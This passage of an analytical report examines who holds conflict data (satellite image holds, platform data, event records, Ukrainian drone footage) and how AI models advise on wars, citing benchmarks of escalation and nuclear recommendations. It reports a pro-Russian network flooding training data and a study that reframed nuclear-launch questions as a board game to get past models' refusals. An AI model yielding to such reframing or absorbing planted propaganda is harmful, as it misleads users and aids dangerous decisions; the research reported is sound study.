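Companies also act on their own initiative, so the opposite view goes too far if it treats them as mere instruments of government. Musk made his 2022 decisions about Ukraine before the Pentagon contracted for Starlink there. Microsoft disabled services for an intelligence unit of a close American ally, and there is no sign that the US government told it to. Amazon's researchers supplied the finding that prompted the June order, and the NSA depended on private companies to learn of the cryptographic weaknesses. Companies seem to have the most freedom when their government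 has no firm view or does not yet know what they know. Csernatoni calls the result a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which states often govern through companies. That description fits these cases better than her comparison with rival nations.

Acting through its companies has drawbacks for Washington. Kerry, who watched foreign customers look for alternatives after the Snowden leaks, argues that the June order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI by treating allies as adversaries. He counts about 46 countries already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

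## Who holds the data about a conflict

In April 2026 the US government asked satellite companies to stop releasing images of the war in Iran and the countries around it. Planet Labs, whose images much of the press relied on, agreed. Nearly three months later, OpenAI held back a model, also at the government's request.

Most people who need to know what is happening in a war are not where the fighting is. Journalists, aid agencies, mediators, war crimes investigators and foreign governments have to work it out from data that others hold.

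| Data | Who usually holds it | Use as evidence | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Companies such as Planet Labs and Vantor; public programmes such as the EU's Copernicus; armed forces | Show damage, graves, troops and ships | Train software to find damaged buildings or vehicles |
| Social media posts | Platforms such as X, Facebook, TikTok and Telegram | Show a strike within minutes, once someone has confirmed the place and date | Train language models; alert analysts to new events |
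| Phone and location data | Mobile operators, app makers, data brokers, intelligence agencies | Show where people have fled | Estimate displacement; help armies choose targets |
| Event records | Research groups such as ACLED and the Uppsala programme | Count attacks and deaths by place and date | Train models that forecast violence |
| Battlefield video | Armies and their drone units | Shows a strike from the attacker's side | Trains drones to recognise targets |

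A picture of a bombed building is most useful as evidence in the days when the attacker is still denying the strike, but it can help train damage-detection software years later. A two-week delay in getting the picture therefore seriously hinders a reporter but barely affects someone training a model. Once trained, though, the model needs new pictures to detect new damage.

### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

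Planet has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, which no other commercial operator matches, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). Its American rival Vantor, formerly Maxar, works closely with the US government and has contracts with fewer news organisations. Planet began restricting its pictures a week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

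| Date (2026) | Planet's restriction | Area | Whose decision, according to Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delay of four days (96 hours) | Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and nearby conflict zones | Planet's |
| 10 March | Delay of 14 days | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Planet's, after consulting experts inside and outside government |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken since 9 March | All of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region | Planet's, at the US government's request |

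In March a Planet spokesperson insisted that no government had required the delay, saying "It is Planet's decision" (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, The Spokesman-Review). But in its April email to customers, Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Planet expected the hold to last until the war ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

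The April rule was backdated to 9 March, which closed off nearly two weeks of images that customers should already have been able to get. By 4 April, the two-week delay had ended for pictures taken up to about 21 March.

Planet promised to make exceptions to its hold on pictures, case by case, for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest". In June Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, complained that people had mischaracterised the hold and said that "all our core customers" still had immediate access to pictures of the area (Altagrove, 2026). Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, so many of those customers are probably governments.

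Vantor set its own limits on who could order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating or under attack. It said in March that it would not delay pictures for journalists in its News Bureau programme, but it has never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. It had also been releasing some images of the region to the media at large, mostly of damage in Iran, but it stopped releasing those from the Gulf within days.

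Planet reopened its archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Israel National News reports that Planet released roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onward. BBC News used the images to study damage in Iran. They show destruction at nearly 800 military sites.

Access has still not fully returned. American operations against Iran resumed in July. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas for which it could not deliver images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. In late November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described Planet's access to the region as partly restored. Researchers can now study much of what they missed in the spring, but they can't count on getting a new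 image of a particular place.

### Why a voluntary request was enough

The US government could have tried to order the hold. Since 1992, every American company with commercial imaging satellites has needed a federal licence, which lets the government make the company withhold pictures for national security, a power known as shutter control. The constitutional protection of the press does little to stop such an order, because it goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper.

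The government has never formally used this power, according to CJR. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Under a 2020 revision of the rules, restrictions were to cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary". A formal order to withhold imagery of all of Iran and the Gulf states with no end date would have been hard to defend under that wording, but a request did not have to meet the same test.

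Money helps explain why companies agree. Some satellite operators earn as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Рудич's *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation. Under the leverage rule, these agencies have leverage over the operators because the operators have no comparable buyer. None of these accounts describes an explicit threat, but a company that depends so heavily on one customer may comply without one.

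Planet told its customers that the U.S. government had asked every provider, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Both statements could be broadly true if officials saw no reason to approach a company that was already restricting imagery of the same area. Outsiders can't check, because the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the main satellite intelligence agencies all declined to comment.

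Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that such limits are "business as usual", except that the public now knows about them. Planet and Maxar had both limited or delayed images of Gaza from October 2023. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from commercial images that the American government had bought. But the 2026 hold was larger and longer than any before it, and gaps appeared well outside the war zone. Рудич lists gaps in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and at an air base in California.

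The hold did no visible damage to Planet's finances at first. Planet Labs (2026) reported record revenue of $94 million for the quarter that ended on 30 April, up 42 percent from a year earlier. But the indefinite hold covered less than four weeks of that quarter, and several competitors have since cited the hold as a reason to buy from them instead.

### What reporters lost and what they used instead

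In the first days of the Iran war, news outlets used commercial satellite images to contradict the Pentagon or to report events before it did. On 2 March CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Several outlets then showed that the United States had probably carried out the strike that killed 175 people at an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon at first disputed this. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) cites news reports that a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, though Hegseth told Congress that the inquiry was still open.

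Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even Planet's first delay was longer, at four days. Other reporters described stories they would have pursued about weapons, troop positions and damage to American bases. Researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat had used Planet's daily coverage to follow ships that carry stolen grain and often fake their reported positions. Images taken only every few days would often miss these ships.

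Some investigators bought images from European, Asian and South American operators. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for one high-resolution image, which a magazine can afford for a single investigation but not for daily monitoring of a region. Others used free images from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The New York Times used them to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island. Bellingcat used Copernicus radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

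The free images are much coarser. Copernicus's main optical satellites, Sentinel-2, record squares of ground ten metres on a side, so a building 20 metres by 20 metres fills four of them. In a commercial image with half-metre squares, the same building fills 1,600. Four squares can show that a building has changed, but not what kind of building it was or what weapon hit it. Investigators lost those details under the restrictions, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). The loss also affected software. One tool built in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza combined European images with sharper American ones.

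The Washington Post's survey of damaged American bases, published in May, shows how much a good team could learn without new commercial images. Iran had released satellite pictures of its successful strikes. The reporters located 128 of these and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images, as Kelevitch (2026) describes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. They also laid the Iranian pictures over the last Planet pictures they could get. They found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

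Iran chose those pictures and had reason to publish hits but not misses, so the survey gives a minimum for the damage and no basis for estimating how accurate Iran's weapons were. In older Planet images, the reporters found ten more damaged structures that Iran had not shown. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet pictures would have made the work more precise and removed any doubt that the images were genuine.

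In late October Bellingcat reported that Copernicus, the EU's public satellite programme, had been releasing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late since March. Such images normally appear within hours. A week later the EU acknowledged "restrictive measures" to protect European interests but would not confirm which areas were affected, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). In July the EU had announced a similar delay for the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, then annulled it two weeks later without explanation. A one-day delay is far milder than Planet's hold, but the Gulf of Oman case shows that the United States can also ask the owners of public satellites to delay images.

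Governments under attack also depended on images from others. Kelevitch points out that a European civilian programme and images from the attacker helped establish what had happened on Arab soil. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Pakistan and Turkey, and Turkey has its own imaging satellites, one of which records details down to 70 centimetres. Kelevitch argues that such measures still don't make the Gulf states independent. Germany has bought exclusive use of satellite capacity from Planet, with the data on European cloud servers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). German agencies get priority over other customers, but Planet is still an American company that needs an American licence.

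### Did the hold protect anyone?

Planet's stated reason was that Iran might use its images to attack American and allied troops and civilians. The general danger was real. Рудич reports that data from foreign satellites had helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf. Iran could also have bought American images through a front company. It appears to have obtained Starlink despite restrictions. Militarnyi cites a Washington Post source who described Iranian troops using the network to command forces and fly attack drones.

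However, no one has shown that Iran used pictures from an American company, and it had other sources. Several outlets reported that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia. It acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. In May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling pictures, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

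A short delay is easier to justify than an indefinite one. A picture of an aircraft on a runway is useful to an attacker for hours or days. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. Older pictures can still help an attacker see whether it has destroyed a large radar, which may take months to replace, or needs to strike again, but Iran was already publishing its own pictures of that damage. Under the leverage rule, the hold probably hindered reporters much more than it hindered Iran, because Iran had a good substitute in time and most reporters had only a poor one.

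Lair suspected that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, a former Maxar manager who now wants to launch a non-profit satellite for journalists and aid groups, suspected something similar. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where, according to Abdel-Ghani, no American troops are officially stationed. This is consistent with their suspicion, but also with a wish to protect Israeli forces, which operate in both places. The officials who could explain the motive have declined to, so it remains unproven.

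There is no public evidence that the hold prevented an attack or changed the course of the war. Its effect on public knowledge is clearer, since the fullest count of damage to American bases appeared only in May, more than two months into the war, and relied on pictures from Iran. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan may make it harder for these companies to refuse the next request.

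### Social media data

Social media posts can partly make up for missing satellite pictures if researchers can find and save them. Platforms have made this harder since 2023. That year Twitter, now X, ended free access to the interface academics had used to collect posts in bulk, and priced large-scale collection at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts applications from academic and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms.

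An investigator can still search X for videos of a strike, but collecting every post from a city over a month has become expensive. A researcher would use such a collection to test whether a viral video was typical or whether a network of fake accounts had spread it. Platforms also decide what stays online. In 2017, YouTube's automated moderation removed large numbers of videos from the war in Syria that human rights groups had been saving as evidence.

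Platforms have become more protective of posts partly because AI developers will pay for them. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth about $60 million a year. In June 2025 X changed its developer terms to stop outsiders from training large AI models on its posts. xAI, which already owned X, uses public posts to train its own model, Grok. One company holds the posts, sets the price for researchers and trains a model that answers questions about the events they describe. EU law gives some researchers a right to access platform data, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing them.

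### Conflict event records

Researchers compile scattered reports into tables with a row for each event. The two best-known collections come from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a non-profit organisation, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University in Sweden. Uppsala records an event only if organised violence killed at least one person. ACLED also includes events without deaths, such as protests and the destruction of property. A drone strike that wrecks an empty power station can therefore appear in ACLED's data but not in Uppsala's.

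Anyone can download Uppsala's main datasets for free and reuse them with credit, but ACLED requires users to register and accept its terms. In 2025 ACLED also introduced different levels of access, so how much detail users can see depends on who they are. ACLED relies largely on grants from governments and foundations, and Uppsala on its university and public research money. Neither has a product like Planet's that could pay for the work if the grants stopped.

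American cuts in 2025 showed how quickly such data can disappear. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funded and many aid agencies used, went offline in January and stayed offline for months. The State Department also ended its support for the Conflict Observatory, through which Raymond's lab at Yale had been tracking Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

Event records are also training data. VIEWS, a forecasting project that began at Uppsala, trains models on past violence to predict deaths up to three years ahead. Both the records and the forecasts depend on someone reporting the violence. If a government blocks the internet while satellite companies withhold their images, fewer reports get out and a district can look calmer in the data than it is. A model trained on those records will learn the same mistake.

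### Ukraine's battlefield data

Drone video is perhaps the scarcest of these kinds of data, and armies hold most of it. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would let allies train their AI models on its combat data, which includes millions of hours of drone footage. That month Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, introduced a secure "dataroom" where developers could train models to detect and intercept attack drones. The dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir.

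In March the ministry widened the offer to allied governments and companies. It described a collection of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The labels matter because a model learns to recognise tanks from pictures in which someone has already marked them, and marking millions of pictures is slow. Partners train their models on a Ukrainian platform without direct access to the sensitive databases, so the raw video stays under Ukraine's control.

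The announcements did not settle who keeps the trained models, which may matter more than who keeps the video, because a model retains much of what is useful in its training data. If a foreign company can keep its model, it can go on using and selling it after Ukraine closes the platform, just as the Pentagon could go on running the copy of Claude it had already installed. If Ukraine keeps a copy or the right to use one, it gets better drones in return for its data. Each partner's agreement could settle the question differently.

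Ukraine's bargaining position is strong for now because no allied army has comparable video of a large drone war. Substitutes such as exercises and computer-generated images leave out much of the smoke, jamming, camouflage and improvised equipment of a real front. Tactics also change within months, so partners will want new data for as long as the fighting continues. After a ceasefire, the data would gradually become outdated and Ukraine's leverage would shrink. Even a state that holds rare data can depend on a foreign supplier, as Ukraine depends on Palantir for the dataroom.

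Ukraine's offer is meant to help its allies build weapons, and it gives journalists and war crimes investigators no new way to check a strike. Like Washington, Ukraine has also moved toward restricting satellite images. In May 2024 it announced a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia might exploit them.

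## How training data shapes the advice models give about conflicts

People who can't get satellite images or event records of a war can ask a chatbot what happened, but the answer may depend on the language they ask in. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested this with questions about airstrikes. They randomly selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from the Uppsala event records, then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

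The death tolls in GPT-3.5's answers were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 points. Answers denying any knowledge of a strike were also about seven times as common in Hebrew as in Arabic. Counting denials as zero deaths raises the average gap between the languages to more than 50 percent. Some Turkish answers about Turkish airstrikes instead described Kurdish fighters killing 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021.

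GPT-3.5 overstated the deaths from Israeli strikes in both Hebrew and Arabic, so the attacker's language does not always hide deaths. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the model's answers with Arabic news reports from the days after each attack, and those reports agreed with the Uppsala records. The model had apparently picked up death tolls from deadlier and more famous attacks. For the 50 Turkish strikes, they found only one with a death toll in a Turkish news report, which may explain why the model so often denied that the strikes had happened.

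A smaller check on GPT-4, covering ten strikes in each conflict, showed the same pattern as GPT-3.5. Newer models have replaced both, and many of them can look up news reports before answering. The size of the gap in these newer models is an open question.

### From a web page to an analyst's screen

A developer first collects text, mostly from the public web, and decides which sites and languages to include and what to filter out. The model learns from this text by predicting the next word. The developer then tunes the model, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, and trains it to refuse some requests. Whoever deploys the model adds instructions and may also give it documents or access to web search. Months later a new version replaces the old one, and any of these choices may have changed.

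| Stage | What the developer decides | What a government or mediator can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | Sites, languages, filters | Usually nothing for a commercial model; some training collections are public |
| Tuning | Which answers to reward | Published principles at most; otherwise only the resulting answers |
| Refusals | Which subjects to block | Whatever test questions bring out |
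| Deployment | Default instructions, search sources | Its own instructions and documents in full, the supplier's only in part |
| Updates | When to replace the model | Differences between old and new answers, while both versions are available |

Users can test a fixed copy of an open-weight model for as long as they like, but the model file doesn't list the texts used in training, so the training data can be as hard to identify as a commercial model's.

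A developer's location affects several of these stages. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which affects what their models refuse. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that Russia's YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all the UN's languages, so Russian texts probably make up a larger share of YandexGPT's training data.

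A user may not notice that an answer is skewed, and the developer may not have noticed either. The leverage rule is little help in judging this kind of influence, because a user who misses the skew concedes something without anyone making a demand or threat.

### State media and propaganda sites

Governments wrote some of the text that developers collect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for long passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found over 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known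 government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They gave several commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

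Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. Almost 80 percent of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction.

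The effect does not seem to be confined to China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, commercial models answering in that language gave more favourable answers about the government where the state controlled the media more tightly. This is only a correlation, though the team reports that it also holds for the newest models available at publication. The questions in the Chinese experiments were about leaders and political institutions. It is reasonable to infer that the same text also skews advice about a war, but the experiments did not test this.

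Unlike China's state media, which presumably wrote for people, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, apparently aimed to flood AI training data. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, French investigators exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

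A third is a high rate, but it depends on which questions the auditors chose. A chatbot can also pick up a false story from a web search rather than from its training. A supplier can remove a site from its search results in an afternoon, but a story absorbed in training may stay until the next model. TildeOpen's developers filtered out the Pravda sites and other sources under EU sanctions before training, and knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda. But a list of banned sites won't catch copies on other sites, and most of the Chinese material in CulturaX came from such copies.

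Training text does not fully explain how models answer questions about conflicts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. The Chinese model DeepSeek had a gap of 40 percentage points between the two languages, the largest of any model tested, and it leaned further towards Beijing's position in English. If training text were the only cause, the Chinese answers would probably lean further, because Beijing has far more influence over what people write in Chinese. The company may have tuned its English answers for foreign readers, but the paper calls this explanation speculative. Outsiders don't have access to DeepSeek's training records, which could settle the question.

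Deliberate or careless changes after training sometimes skew a model's answers. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered its answers towards a particular political topic. Users noticed that change, but a slight bias in how a model describes one side's ceasefire violations would be much harder to spot.

### How readily models recommend force

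An analyst may also ask a model what a government should do. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared the recommendations of seven models. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Inserting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses.

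In the escalation scenarios, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the only options were to use force or not, those three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. All seven models tested date from 2024 and have been superseded, so the ranking is not useful for choosing a model today.

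In the 2025 test, Gemini mostly chose to threaten force rather than use it when given that third option, so its apparent tendency to choose force depended partly on the options offered. The small Llama model chose force far more often than its larger counterpart from the same company. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to how hawkish its advice will be.

The same two organisations published a second test in August 2026, this time on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest rate of the eight,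 and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality is also a poor guide to a model's advice. Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of cases.

The country receiving the advice affected the nuclear rate more than the wording did. Averaged across models, the rate was 31 percent when the adviser served North Korea and 10 percent when it served the United States. Sentences stressing that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option changed the rate by at most 8 points. Some states do threaten early nuclear use, so the difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias. Pakistan, which had the second-highest rate, makes this threat to deter a conventional attack. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, the United States was among the countries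 that models most often advised to use force. The two tests measure different things, and together they don't clearly show which countries models favour.

The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two analysts in the same ministry could therefore ask an identical question and get opposite recommendations.

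### Simulated nuclear crises

Multiple-choice questions leave out the opponent's reply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

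In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes rather than an all-out attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Two of its games ended in full nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that the simulated accidents then escalated. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

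Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95 percent of games and nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers comes from the counting. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions per turn, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. The rest of the gap probably reflects the set-up, since the games rewarded winning and in some of them a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Low rates in single answers can add up to a high risk over a long crisis, but Payne's figure isn't a forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

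Language can matter here as much as it did for death tolls. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the same final decision in a fictional conflict, in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. In the version where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of the English runs and 13 percent of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

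The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude the English prompt, it launched 37 percent of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent if told to reason in English. Oddly, the same prompt had produced a launch rate of only 40 percent without any instruction about reasoning, so adding one sentence more than doubled the rate. With 30 runs per condition the exact percentages are rough, but the increase is too large to be chance.

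Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. Such refusals would not stop a determined military planner, who could get around them the same way.

### What the tests leave out

Neither benchmark has correct answers to compare with, and the nuclear one has no human answers either, so the nuclear benchmark can't show that a ministry would get more aggressive advice from a model than from its own staff. Earlier research gives some reason to worry. Payne and Touchent both cite a 2024 study of a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The models in that study are older than the study itself.

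The fixed options also leave out much of what diplomacy involves. In a rerun of a sample of the nuclear benchmark's questions with "None of the above" added as a choice, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions. Mediators spend much of a negotiation on conditional offers, so a test that forces a choice between cooperating and refusing may badly understate how useful a model could be.

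A ministry or peace organisation would also add its own instructions and documents, which could change the answers in either direction. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. The tests would need repeating after every update. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already replaced the model versions tested in the 2026 studies, and the published scores don't apply to the new ones.

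The evidence so far concerns the advice models give, and no study has shown that this advice changed a real decision about a war or a peace agreement. Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research. An experiment could give a model's recommendation to randomly chosen officers in an exercise and compare their choices with those of officers who received none. Even a large effect in the exercise would not show how a model's advice affects a president's decisions, because a recommendation normally passes through several people who may reject it.

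### When both sides ask the same model

Governments often consult several advisers in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. This works only if the advisers make different mistakes.

Suppose a government asks three advisers whether an opponent will back down, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If all three repeat the same model's answer, they are all wrong whenever the model is wrong, so the chance is 20 percent, which is 25 times higher. The government will probably still be more confident than if it had asked only one adviser, because all three agree.

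Real models fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard formula turns a correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of advisers and *ρ* is the correlation. Ten copies at 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the experiment, a market of ten such copies answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 percent that a single copy managed.

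The table applies that correlation to the three advisers. Its middle row assumes that all three share one answer 68 percent of the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Advisers' errors | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Correlation of 0.68 | 13.9% | 16.9% |
| Fully correlated | 20% | 20% |

Buying models from different companies may do little to avoid shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same web data and tune their models in similar ways. Some of the correlation, however, comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even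 if they had nothing else in common. Human experts would also share errors on events that surprised everyone. The figures show that different models often fail together, but not how much worse they are at this than a panel of people.

Shared errors become more dangerous when the advisers serve opposing sides. Suppose two governments each ask a model whether the other will give way, and each answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrongly optimistic. If the errors are independent, both governments are wrongly optimistic 4 percent of the time. If both use the same model and its errors coincide, this happens 20 percent of the time, and in those cases both governments hold firm, each expecting the other to yield. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared system can look like the best choice to every user and still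 leave them worse off as a group.

A shared error can also be harmless or even calming. When Payne had GPT-5.2 play against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. The two pairs played different scenarios, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models. But it suggests that the danger depends on whether the shared model tends towards escalation or restraint, and two governments using it would have little way to find out before a crisis.

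A shared model also does not guarantee that opponents will work from the same facts. If Israeli and Palestinian negotiators had each asked GPT-3.5 in their own language how many people the same airstrike had killed, they would probably have received different death tolls, both too high.

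## What mediators and monitors can use

Mediators mostly use AI to translate and transcribe, work out what each party wants, consult people who cannot come to the talks, draft text, and monitor whether the parties keep their promises.

| Task | Computing | Data | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and transcription | One ordinary machine can be enough | Recordings, and examples of local dialects | Speakers must not fear whoever receives the recording |
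| Analysing positions | Very little | Confidential notes from the talks | Parties must believe the notes will not leak |
| Consultation | Little | Answers from every side, including people who are offline | Participants need protection from reprisals |
| Drafting | Little | Earlier agreements, and what each party could accept | Neither party may see the text as the other's |
| Monitoring | The most, if it covers live video or satellite images | Images, sensor readings and reports from the ground | Both sides must accept the findings |

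### The UN's dialogues in Yemen and Libya

On 8 and 9 June 2020 the office of Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy for Yemen, held three hours of online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), who have both run such dialogues, call it the first AI-powered consultation of its kind in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*. The office used Remesh, a commercial platform from an American start-up that lets one moderator question up to 1,000 people at once.

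Participants type an answer to the moderator's question and then judge some of the other answers, which appear without names. Nobody could rate 500 answers in the time available, so the software uses these partial votes to estimate each answer's support in the whole group. It also groups similar answers. The moderator reviews the results before the next round of questions. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) describes this cycle from the documentation of a prototype.

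*UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (OSESGY, 2020) reports that 95 percent of participants thought a nationwide ceasefire necessary for fighting COVID-19, and 85 percent called it important and urgent to resume peace talks. Paying civil servants' salaries had 99 percent support, and 76 percent ranked it first among the economic and humanitarian measures. The ranking is probably the most useful of these figures, since a mediator has to know which of many popular measures to press for first.

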